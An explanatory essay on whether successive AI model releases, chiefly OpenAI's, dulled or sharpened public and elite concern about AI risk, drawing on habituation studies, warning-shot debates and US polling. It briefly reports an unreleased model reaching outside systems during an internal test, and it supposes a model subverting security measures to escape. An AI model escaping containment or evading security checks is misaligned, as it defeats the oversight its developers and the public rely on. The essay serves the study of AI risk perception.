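# Normalization versus alarm: how successive AI releases changed public and elite views of AI risk

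## What is the disagreement about, and which releases and warnings does it concern?

Since late 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) companies have released a long series of increasingly powerful models to the public. The best known come from OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Over the same period, researchers and some of the companies' own leaders have warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Observers disagree about how the releases affected people's response to these warnings. Some think the steady releases got people used to a danger they would otherwise have resisted, while others think most people took the danger seriously only after they had used the models.

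Normalization occurs when people come to treat a growing danger as ordinary because it arrives in small steps. The usual illustration is a frog that leaps out of boiling water but stays in a pot that heats slowly, though real frogs climb out as the water warms.

The strongest form of the normalization claim is that people notice every release, but they compare each new model with the one they used a few months earlier, find it somewhat better, and adjust. Nobody goes in one day from GPT-2, which in 2019 managed rudimentary reading comprehension, to a 2026 model that can break into well-protected computer systems, so nobody feels how large the difference is. Each release that passes without disaster also seems to count against the people who gave the warnings. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to plane crashes and steel-plant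 explosions, where investigators usually find a string of earlier near misses. Because nothing terrible had followed and staff had reasons to look away, they concluded that the danger was overblown. *Everything's normal until it's not*, another essay on the forum, predicts that the coming years will seem normal until something bad happens.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the boiling-frog metaphor to make a different point. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis holds that an AI catastrophe could itself build up gradually, through many smaller disruptions that wear down political and economic institutions. The normalization claim is instead about people getting used to the danger, and it could be true even if the catastrophe came suddenly.

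The alarm claim begins with ChatGPT. Alarm here means a marked rise in the share of an audience that regards AI as dangerous, or in how strongly it holds that view. Before November 2022, the evidence that language models were advancing quickly was mostly in research papers and programmers' tools. When OpenAI warned in 2019 that people might misuse GPT-2, it also withheld the full model, so readers largely had to take its word. ChatGPT let anyone see for themselves what a language model could do. OpenAI's staff expected far fewer users than it attracted. An account reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) describes a staff betting pool on the number of first-week users, in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 100 million monthly users within two months. According to the alarm claim, those users were ready to believe the warnings of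 2023 because they had just held a conversation with a machine. Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup*, published on the first anniversary of the launch, attributes a similar aim to OpenAI, which it says wanted to "drip feed awareness" of how advanced AI had become.

Both claims can be true, for different people or in different years. ChatGPT may have startled the public in 2023, and the same public may have been bored by its successors by 2025. But for any one audience over any one period, worry should rise as the models improve if alarm dominates, and stay level or fall if normalization does.

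### Why OpenAI releases models in steps

The dispute centres on iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a series of gradually stronger models to the public instead of one much stronger model later. OpenAI has used the phrase since at least the launch of ChatGPT, which the company announced as the latest step in such a series.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, sets out the full argument for releasing AI gradually. The company defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI expected such systems to make the world change much faster, and it doubted that anyone could work out the right rules in advance, since most expert predictions about AI had failed. It therefore wanted to make its mistakes early, on weaker systems, and to avoid a situation with only one chance to get things right. It also argued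 that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the good and bad sides of AI for themselves, adapt the economy and pass regulation. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

OpenAI later made the same argument more confidently. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for tracking catastrophic risks, OpenAI (2023) credited iterative deployment with improving its safety work. It went further in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, writing that it had once pictured AGI as a sudden moment and had withheld GPT-2 with that in mind. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It called the release of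 ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected a sudden leap saw a setback for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

Critics attacked both the history and the forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. Documents from 2019 partly support his complaint. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it withheld the full model but released a much smaller one. It then released larger versions, and in *GPT-2 1.5B release* it presented the last of them as completing a trial of staged release. During the trial, according to *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company testified in Congress about synthetic media and outside researchers studied how to detect machine-written text. GPT-2 was thus an early case of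 gradual release, and a fairly good example of people using the time it gave them.

The forecast is the weaker part of OpenAI's case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, asked in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) what the company meant by "continuous" progress, and called its messages about the expected pace confusing. The pace matters because small steps give society time only if they are also slow. OpenAI had conceded in 2023 that even a transition that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages, and that developers might have to slow down together to let society keep up.

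The word "adapt" also covers two different outcomes, a difficulty that no forecast settles. People who adapt to a danger may have learned how it works, written rules for it and built defences, or they may simply have stopped reacting. The two can look alike from outside, since both produce a calm public. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives an example. Computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to pass for a person, and staff found it "a little strange how much daily life just kept going". Someone who thinks people are preparing can take this as proof that society absorbs large changes without panic. Someone who thinks they are becoming desensitized can answer that this milestone had been discussed for decades as a sign that something momentous was near, and it passed without effect.

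One way to tell the outcomes apart is to ask whether people used the time for what OpenAI said it was for. OpenAI itself judged public understanding to be poor in November 2025, writing that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and that the gap between how people used AI and what it could do was "immense". This is a developer's impression, not survey data, but OpenAI had the most reason to report success. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, another forum essay, makes the same complaint from the perspective of those worried about AI, and adds that public institutions had taken in as little as the public. On regulation, OpenAI asked in the same November post for minimal extra rules on systems about as capable as those then available.

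OpenAI's position changed in 2026. In June, US officials asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to let them approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). In August, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, cited a recent "jump" in capabilities, asked Congress for mandatory national rules and endorsed state bills that the company had earlier declined to back. By the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before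 any such training run at the frontier continued. In 2023 the company had argued that releasing models was the way to find out what was safe, but it now wants much of the evidence during training, before the public has any experience of the model.

### The releases and warnings, 2019 to 2026

The table follows OpenAI's models because they form the longest public series. It leaves out many minor versions. "Delay" marks a decision or request to hold a model back.

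| Date | Kind | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | Delay | OpenAI announces GPT-2 but releases only a small version |
| 5 November 2019 | Release | Full GPT-2 |
| 11 June 2020 | Release | GPT-3, for selected developers |
| 30 November 2022 | Release | ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | Release | GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Warning | Pause letter: an open letter asks AI labs to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months |
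| 30 May 2023 | Warning | Extinction statement: one sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 13 May 2024 | Release | GPT-4o |
| 12 September 2024 | Release | o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering |
| 27 February 2025 | Release | GPT-4.5 |
| 7 August 2025 | Release | GPT-5 |
| 11 December 2025 | Release | GPT-5.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | Release | GPT-5.4 |
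| 23 April 2026 | Release | GPT-5.5 |
| 26 June 2026 | Delay | Press reports that the US government has asked OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6 |
| 18 August 2026 | Delay | OpenAI announces a pause in its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September 2026 | Warning | OpenAI gives its Astra model the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity |
| 3 September 2026 | Release | GPT-6 Astra begins to reach users |
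| 8 September 2026 | Warning | An AI researcher resigns in public |
| 12 September 2026 | Warning | Heads of AI companies call for slower development |
| 28 September 2026 | Delay | OpenAI calls off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November 2026 | Release | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Releases came closer together. Almost 29 months separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5.4 by seven weeks. This fits the normalization claim, which needs many small steps, but a small change in version number can hide a large change in what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is rated "Critical" if it can find previously unknown security holes and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, given suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human direction. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came eleven weeks after the first such rating, is also rated "Critical".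 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with better results at lower cost, and Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, describes a model that can match a slide template down to the font size. Toward the end of the article, Riley also reports the rating and the tighter safeguards that came with it.

### Whose views, and which views

This history compares the public's views with those of two elite groups, governments and AI insiders. The public knows AI mainly through released products and the news. Governments, meaning lawmakers and officials, can also call witnesses and demand briefings, and they leave a record of hearings, orders and laws. AI insiders, the people who study and build AI, often see a model months before anyone else does, so the timing of its public release can't calm or alarm them the way it might a customer.

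Surveys measure at least three things. General concern is whether people say that AI worries them or will do harm, with no particular catastrophe named. Extinction concern is whether they say that AI could end or threaten the human race. Priority is how high they rank AI among the issues on which they vote, spend or act. A voter can worry about AI and jobs, doubt that AI will kill everyone, and rank the issue below food prices. If general concern rises while priority stays near zero, each side of the dispute can cite survey results that seem to support it.

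The best evidence that opinion has changed comes from polls that ask a question in the same words at several dates, because small changes of wording can move answers more than a year of events does. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully agree that AI "could" end humanity and deny that it "will". Results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. A probability sample is drawn at random from the population, while an opt-in panel takes whoever signs up, and people who answer online surveys for small rewards may use AI more than their neighbours do. A biased panel can still show a trend if its bias stays the same. The margin of error covers only the chance variation in random sampling. For a share near 50% in a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. For the change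 between two such polls it is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance. A subgroup of 250 people has a margin of about 6 points in a single poll, and claims about young people or heavy users of AI often rest on groups of that size.

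## How could gradual releases dull the sense of danger, and how could they sharpen it?

A poll can show that people grew more or less worried about AI without showing why. Either change could have several causes, which have different implications, above all for how long a shock should last.

### Getting used to new conditions

Habituation means reacting less to something as it is repeated. People who move next to a railway line, for example, soon sleep through the trains. With a shifting baseline, people still react to what is unusual, but their sense of what is usual changes, as when they compare each new model only with the last one. Either process would make a steady run of AI releases less striking, but with a shifting baseline, people could still be startled by a large jump.

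Some of the best measurements of a shifting baseline concern the weather. For *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts containing weather words with how far the temperature was from its 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties. They also included the previous 15 years of temperatures, to see whether people who had recently lived through unusual weather remarked on it less.

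In the coldest quarter of the data, people at first commented more during a week 3°C below the old average, but after more than five years of such weeks they no longer remarked on them. Comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years before. Moore and colleagues applied this moving baseline to projections of the 21st century under high emissions. The projected temperatures rose a great deal, but a typical year was only slightly warmer than people would have come to expect, and 26% of years were cooler than expected.

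People had stopped commenting on unusual temperatures that still bothered them. Moore and colleagues tested whether people had learned to cope by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

That is good evidence of normalization in what people talk about. Popular Science noted in *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* that the study does not establish whether commenting less changes what people think about climate change. In a preliminary analysis, Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change was related to how unusual local temperatures were by recent standards. They also warned that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

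The weather result is hard to apply to AI because people adjust to weather slowly. If they got used to AI at the same pace, then in late 2026 they would be comparing new models with those of 2018 to 2024, a period that begins before GPT-2, and they should still be amazed. For releases to dull alarm within a year or two, people must adjust to software much faster. Perhaps they do, since many use a chatbot every day, while unusual weather in a given week of March comes at most once a year, but the weather data can't show whether this is so.

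### Failed warnings and useful products

Warnings that seem to fail can also dull alarm, and a listener who becomes less worried may be reasoning well. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the view that every release carries a 20% chance of disaster, and 50% to the view that releases are harmless. If the first view were true, the chance of five safe releases in a row would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. After five safe releases, the listener should lower the probability of that view from 50% to about 25%. But those releases are no evidence against a warning that the danger starts at a level of capability nobody has reached yet, because people who hold that view also expected them to be safe. The pause letter, for instance, was about systems stronger than GPT-4. A listener who remembers only that experts predicted trouble and none came will discount both warnings equally.

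Useful products also earn goodwill. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites reports that some military personnel who were sceptical of AI tools, or even hostile to them, softened after using them under the time pressure of real operations. Goodwill need not make anyone think AI is safe. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work may still worry about AI but oppose a rule that would take the chatbot away.

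This conflict between worry and benefit is central to the best-known account of why public attention fades. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. Next, people learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the threat, and others get bored. By this time, a newer issue is usually competing for attention. In the last stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, though the problem itself may be no smaller.

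Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the cycle if only a minority suffered from it, if the arrangements behind it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not, or no longer, exciting in itself. AI easily meets the second condition but fits the third poorly, at least while companies keep releasing models that people want to try.

Downs based all this on his own reading of American politics, with the environment as his main example. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his account in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Across the five areas where they could compare the years on either side of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards than before, which supports Downs's claim that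 an issue rarely sinks back to its old obscurity. The figure is rough because areas that peaked in the 1940s had only seven earlier years for comparison, and one of the five, education, was busiest in the final decade by the paper's own count. Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked a decade later. Agencies may therefore keep working on an issue after the public has lost interest in it.

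### What people learn from seeing the product

Trying a model can persuade people of the danger when years of argument have not, but Holly Elmore's experience suggests that it mainly alarms those who already had some theory of the danger. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore recalls seeing a computer talk and knowing at once that AI beyond the human level would arrive within Elmore's lifetime. But Elmore had already spent years working out what such a machine would imply, and writes that "most of the action happened beforehand in my head". A newcomer could have the same conversation and see no reason for alarm.

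News coverage reaches people who never try the product, and it can frighten them out of proportion to the harm done. The Option Space, a newsletter that has reviewed past disasters for lessons about AI, describes the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant released a negligible amount of radiation and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes after intense coverage, conflicting official statements and a film about a similar accident that had opened 12 days earlier. A new AI model gives journalists a reason to write about AI's risks again, although they may write about the model's price and features instead.

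Repeated incidents may also gradually raise concern. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, gives one person's impression that more and more people have become concerned over the past 15 years or so, and very quickly since the start of 2026, without a catastrophe to trigger the change. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* draws the opposite lesson from the gradual arrival of armed robots. Drones dropped tear gas on people in 2018 and 2024, and Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026. The tear gas caused regional outrage, the robot assaults became defence-industry news, and no single event shocked the world. A series of incidents probably raises concern only if people see them as symptoms of one problem.

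### The fire alarm argument

People who see a danger may still hold back for fear of looking foolish. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, bases an argument about AI on this reluctance. It starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students answered questionnaires while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. When all three people were real students, five out of eight groups never reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so they all saw calm faces.

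Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works by ending this stand-off. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could dispute any sign short of AGI itself. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, observers mostly concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. Even the people closest to an invention often misjudge how soon it will arrive. In 1901, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky concluded that people waiting for a clear signal would wait until it was too late.

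The record since then is mixed. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a question-and-answer page on AI safety, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signs of AGI. Machines have since managed all of them, without any general agreement that AGI was near. But Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep ridiculing fears of extinction almost to the end, and by September 2026 some company heads were asking for slower development. That counts against his prediction of how elites would behave but barely weakens his central claim, which is hard to refute because he can cite any remaining disagreement as proof that the alarm has not rung.

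The fullest reply came from Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, who doubted that even real fire alarms work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while a fire alarm rang. Grace accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but thought they usually do react after noticing more evidence, talking about it, and following the few who are willing to look silly first. Evidence that others can check makes this easier, because asking "have you seen GPT-3 though?" is less embarrassing than confessing that AI seems scary. A visible product can thus make an expert's warning more credible, and a layperson's worry can seem more respectable when a respected expert shares it. Grace suggested that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than the Go-playing program AlphaGo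 was, because someone else had then taken responsibility for judging the danger.

The main dispute is over how well this slower process works, and one of Grace's own examples shows why. Grace lists the ozone layer as a danger that people acted on without an alarm, and cites a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that seems to have led to national bans on the chemicals responsible. The Option Space gives more credit to the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which followed a decade of successful industry lobbying. On either account, 13 years passed between the first scientific warning and the 1987 treaty. Grace admits that this way of responding does not look obviously good enough for AI.

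### Warning shots

The standard for a warning shot is lower than for a fire alarm. The event only has to make a future danger vivid while there is still time to prevent it. *The Option Space* counts any event that does this for policymakers and the public, including a demonstration of what a system can do, and suggests that ChatGPT qualifies. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term more narrowly, for a public display of misalignment in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions without killing everyone. That definition would exclude ChatGPT's release. The essay adds that early writers on AI safety often expected no such display, because AI would go from seemingly harmless to catastrophic too quickly, and that this now looks less likely. Gradual development gives people more chances to see a weak system fail, but it may also make each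 failure look only slightly worse than the last.

People can see the same failure and disagree about what it means. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in 2023, the writer Gwern remarked that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a passage quoted by a commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. By definition, a warning shot comes before anything terrible has happened, so a sceptic can call it a minor bug. Some failures would be harder to dismiss. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thought it would be enough to catch a model subverting security measures, if only an attempt to escape could explain its behaviour.

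Even a disaster that everyone blames on AI might not lead to restraint. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that people would also have to turn against further development, and that most of the likely disasters probably wouldn't have this effect. After a large cyberattack, for example, governments might buy more AI for defence. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a hypothetical case in which a terrorist tricks an AI into helping make a bioweapon, and AI companies then argue that a smarter model would have recognized the trick.

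Sceptics often bring up Covid-19. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and finds that governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* is similarly doubtful about policy. Readers who discussed it offered another possible explanation: hardly anyone had organized seriously to demand preparedness.

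The record for nuclear accidents is less gloomy. According to the newsletter The Option Space, Three Mile Island led to reforms in the United States but no treaty. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to two binding conventions within five months, partly because fallout crossed borders and an international agency was ready to draft them. Fukushima in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. These cases show that the size of a disaster is a poor guide to the response, but the newsletter chose famous ones, so they cannot show how often warning shots lead to action.

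### A simple model of surprise

A small piece of arithmetic shows what a shifting baseline would do by itself. The model is purely illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI. Let surprise, d, be the gap between what AI can do and what people are used to. Before each new release people close a fraction a of the gap, and the release then adds a step of size g:

d(next) = (1 − a)d + g

If the steps stay the same size, surprise levels off at d = g/a, the point where people get used to exactly as much as each release adds. With a = 0.5 and g = 1, d is 2. The table starts from this point and adds one extra jump of 6. Its scales are arbitrary.

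| Release | Capability | What people are used to | Surprise (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Release with the extra jump | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| Next release | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Next release | 19 | 15.5 | 3.5 |
| Next release | 20 | 17.25 | 2.75 |

Capability doubles over these five releases, but surprise ends only slightly higher than it began. If worry follows surprise, it eventually levels off when capability rises by the same amount with each release, however capable the models become, and it keeps rising only if the increases keep growing. If each increase were 0.1 larger than the last, surprise would eventually rise by 0.2 per release.

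Suppose people in the model close half the gap each year, regardless of how many releases there are. Replacing one yearly step of 1 with two half-yearly steps of 0.5 lowers the peak of surprise from 2 to about 1.7, but the average over the year stays at about 1.4. Smaller, more frequent releases would then dull alarm mainly if people respond to peaks, for example if they call their representative only when something shocks them.

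The argument that gradual releases dull the sense of danger makes a big assumption, which is that worry fades when surprise does. Moore and colleagues found that weather still worsened people's moods after they had stopped remarking on it. People could likewise stop being surprised by AI, and stop talking about it, without worrying any less.

### Falling worry and level worry

Worry about AI can fall or stay level as AI improves. Suppose half of a country's adults say AI worries them, and half say so again three years later, when the models are far stronger. Some observers would call this normalization, because worry did not rise with the danger.

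Others would object that worry can stay level for sensible reasons. Yudkowsky argues, with an example borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people should start thinking about it today. Someone who did so would have no reason to be more alarmed when the ship passed Jupiter on schedule. Similarly, someone worried in 2023 about where AI was heading may have expected roughly the models of 2026. Safeguards might also have improved, so that the danger grew more slowly than the models' capabilities. And a yes-or-no survey question can hide rising worry, since someone who goes from mild unease to dread still counts as one worried respondent.

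The disagreement is therefore partly about what should determine how much people worry. People who think worry should rise with AI's capabilities will see steady survey results as a sign of normalization. Others think worry should reflect the whole future people expect, so they will want to know what respondents had expected, how strongly they feel and whether they are doing anything about it before drawing that conclusion.

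Falling worry is harder to reconcile with the alarm claim, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on the starting point. In the table, surprise falls by almost two-thirds from its peak and still ends above its original level, much as Downs expected of public attention. Someone who measures only from the peak will report a collapse and miss the lasting rise since before the jump. If worry drops below its level before the shock while the steps are as large as ever, a baseline that shifts at a constant speed cannot explain it. Either people are then adapting faster than before, or there is another cause, such as boredom, goodwill towards a useful product or a loss of faith in the people who gave the warnings.

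## Did American concern rise, level off or fall after ChatGPT?

American concern about AI rose sharply once, in the first half of 2023, and the best measure of general concern has stayed near its new level since. Worry about extinction and overall harm fell in 2024, then climbed back to about its 2023 level. Expectations of job losses were higher in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier reading.

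Few pollsters have repeated the same questions about AI for long enough to show how American concern has changed, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes comparable long-run data as rare. Pew Research Center (2026) has one of the longest series, with six readings since 2021. McClain and Park (2026) present them as a single trend in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest results of a yearly survey with Bentley University. Pew and Gallup both recruit their panels at random. Quinnipiac University (2026) and Monmouth University (2023) survey random samples by telephone, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys of largely the same people.

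The extinction series comes from an opt-in panel and starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). YouGov (2025) adds a series on the effect people expect AI to have on society. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) excludes opt-in polls, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample. Bias that large would make a single result unreliable, but not necessarily a trend.

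The figures below are percentages of US adults, or of workers where marked. Each date is the month interviewing ended or, for Quinnipiac, the month the university published the result.

| Question | Pollster | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 37 (Nov 2021), 38 (Dec 2022) | 52 (Aug) | 51 (Aug) | 50 (Jun) | 52 (Jun) |
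| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | – | 46 (Apr), 43 (Nov) | 39 (Mar), 36 (Dec) | 37 (Mar), 43 (Jun) | 45 (Apr) |
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence | Monmouth University | 44 (Apr 2015) | 55 (Jan) | – | – | – |
| AI would do society more harm than good | Monmouth University | 42 (Apr 2015) | 41 (Jan) | – | – | – |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | – | 40 | 31 (May) | 31 | 39 (May) |
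| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov | – | – | 42 (Mar), 34 (Dec) | 40 (Mar), 41 (Apr), 47 (Jun) | 46 (Apr) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University | – | – | – | 44 (Apr) | 55 (Mar) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | – | – | – | – | 42 (Mar), 39 (Jul) |
| AI will reduce US jobs within 10 years | Gallup | – | 75 | 75 (May) | 73 | 79 (May) |
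| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | – | – | 64 (Aug) | – | 71 (Jun) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University | – | – | – | 56 (Apr) | 70 (Mar) |
| Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (workers) | Quinnipiac University | – | 24 (May) | – | 21 (Apr) | 30 (Mar) |

### The record before ChatGPT

Only one of these series starts well before ChatGPT. Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, and 44% were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth asked 805 adults the same question on 26–30 January 2023, 55% were worried. The 11-point rise is probably real, since the margin of error for the change is about 6.5 points (√(3.1² + 5.7²)). Most of the rise was in the share who were very worried, which grew from 16% to 25%.

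The second poll came eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when 60% of respondents had already heard of products like it. Two polls eight years apart can't show whether worry rose gradually or jumped at the end. People who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, which is one hint that there was no jump.

Opinions about more ordinary harm hardly changed over the same eight years. The share of Americans who thought AI would do society more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, and the share who expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Monmouth took the harm question from a 1987 survey by Cambridge Reports, in which 39% gave the pessimistic answer. The pessimistic share was therefore about the same in 2023 as in 1987, but the share of optimists fell from 20% to 9% as more people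 chose "equal amounts".

Many Americans already worried about AI and human survival when researchers and company leaders issued their warnings in 2023. That worry began before YouGov first asked about extinction, in April 2023, and may have been close to its peak at that time.

### The jump of 2023

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38% on 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% on 31 July–6 August 2023. This is the clearest change in the whole record. The December share was one point higher than in November 2021. Respondents could also say they were more excited than concerned, or equally both.

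The 14-point rise is too large to be due to chance. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the margin for a change between two equally precise polls is about 2.5 points. Most of the newly concerned seem to have been equally concerned and excited before, since that group shrank from 46% to 36% while the excited group fell from 15% to 10%.

The 2021 question was slightly different. As Roser notes, it began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", whereas later versions asked only about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The new wording might have hidden a small change between 2021 and 2022, but it can't have produced the jump, because the surveys before and after it used the same wording.

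The timing fits poorly with a simple version of the alarm claim. Concern had not changed two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when most people had yet to try it. It changed at some point in the next seven months, as ChatGPT spread, GPT-4 came out, and the pause letter and the extinction statement made headlines. We can't tell from two measurements which of these mattered most.

Other before-and-after comparisons also show that concern rose. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked Americans the same questions in late 2021 and in April and May 2023, and found that respondents saw AI as significantly more of a threat in 2023. A summary by the Sentience Institute (2023), the think tank that runs this survey, also reports that people expected more harm from AI than before.

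Workers also grew more anxious about technology. According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023), 22% worried that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 15% in 2021. The share had stayed between 13% and 17% since 2017, and other worries about work, such as layoffs, were stable, so workers had not simply become more worried about their jobs in general. However, Gallup (2023) interviewed only 491 employed adults, so the change has a margin of error of roughly 5 points if the 2021 sample was of similar size. Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's US social research, told Axios (*New office lingo*, 2023) that ChatGPT seemed the obvious catalyst.

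### Three years at the same level

After the jump, the Pew Research Center figure leveled off. It was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. GPT-4 was the leading public model at the start of this period, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the end. General concern is therefore best described as having taken a lasting step up, which partly supports both sides of the dispute. Something in 2023 alarmed people, and they did not calm down afterwards. But, as normalization predicts, they also did not grow more alarmed as the models became far more capable.

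Worry could have risen a good deal without changing the results, however, because the question measures only whether concern outweighs excitement. Concern also kept rising among adults under 30 while the total held steady. Until June 2024 everyone answered online. Later surveys included some telephone interviews, but most people still answered online, so the change in method is unlikely to have concealed much.

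In March 2026, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said slower (Quinnipiac University, 2026). For about half the public, this is evidence against another possible explanation of a plateau, that people saw the progress coming and had already worried about it in 2023. However, people's memories of what they expected are unreliable.

### Extinction concern fell and came back

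Fear of extinction from AI changed over time. In the first poll, on 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults, by far the largest sample in the record, how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%.

Critics on social media pointed out that the poll had led up to this question with one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted the pause letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore repeated the poll on 7–11 April with 1,000 adult citizens. This time the question about a pause came later, AI was one of nine possible causes of extinction, and people who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity skipped the question about concern. The total who were concerned was again 46%.

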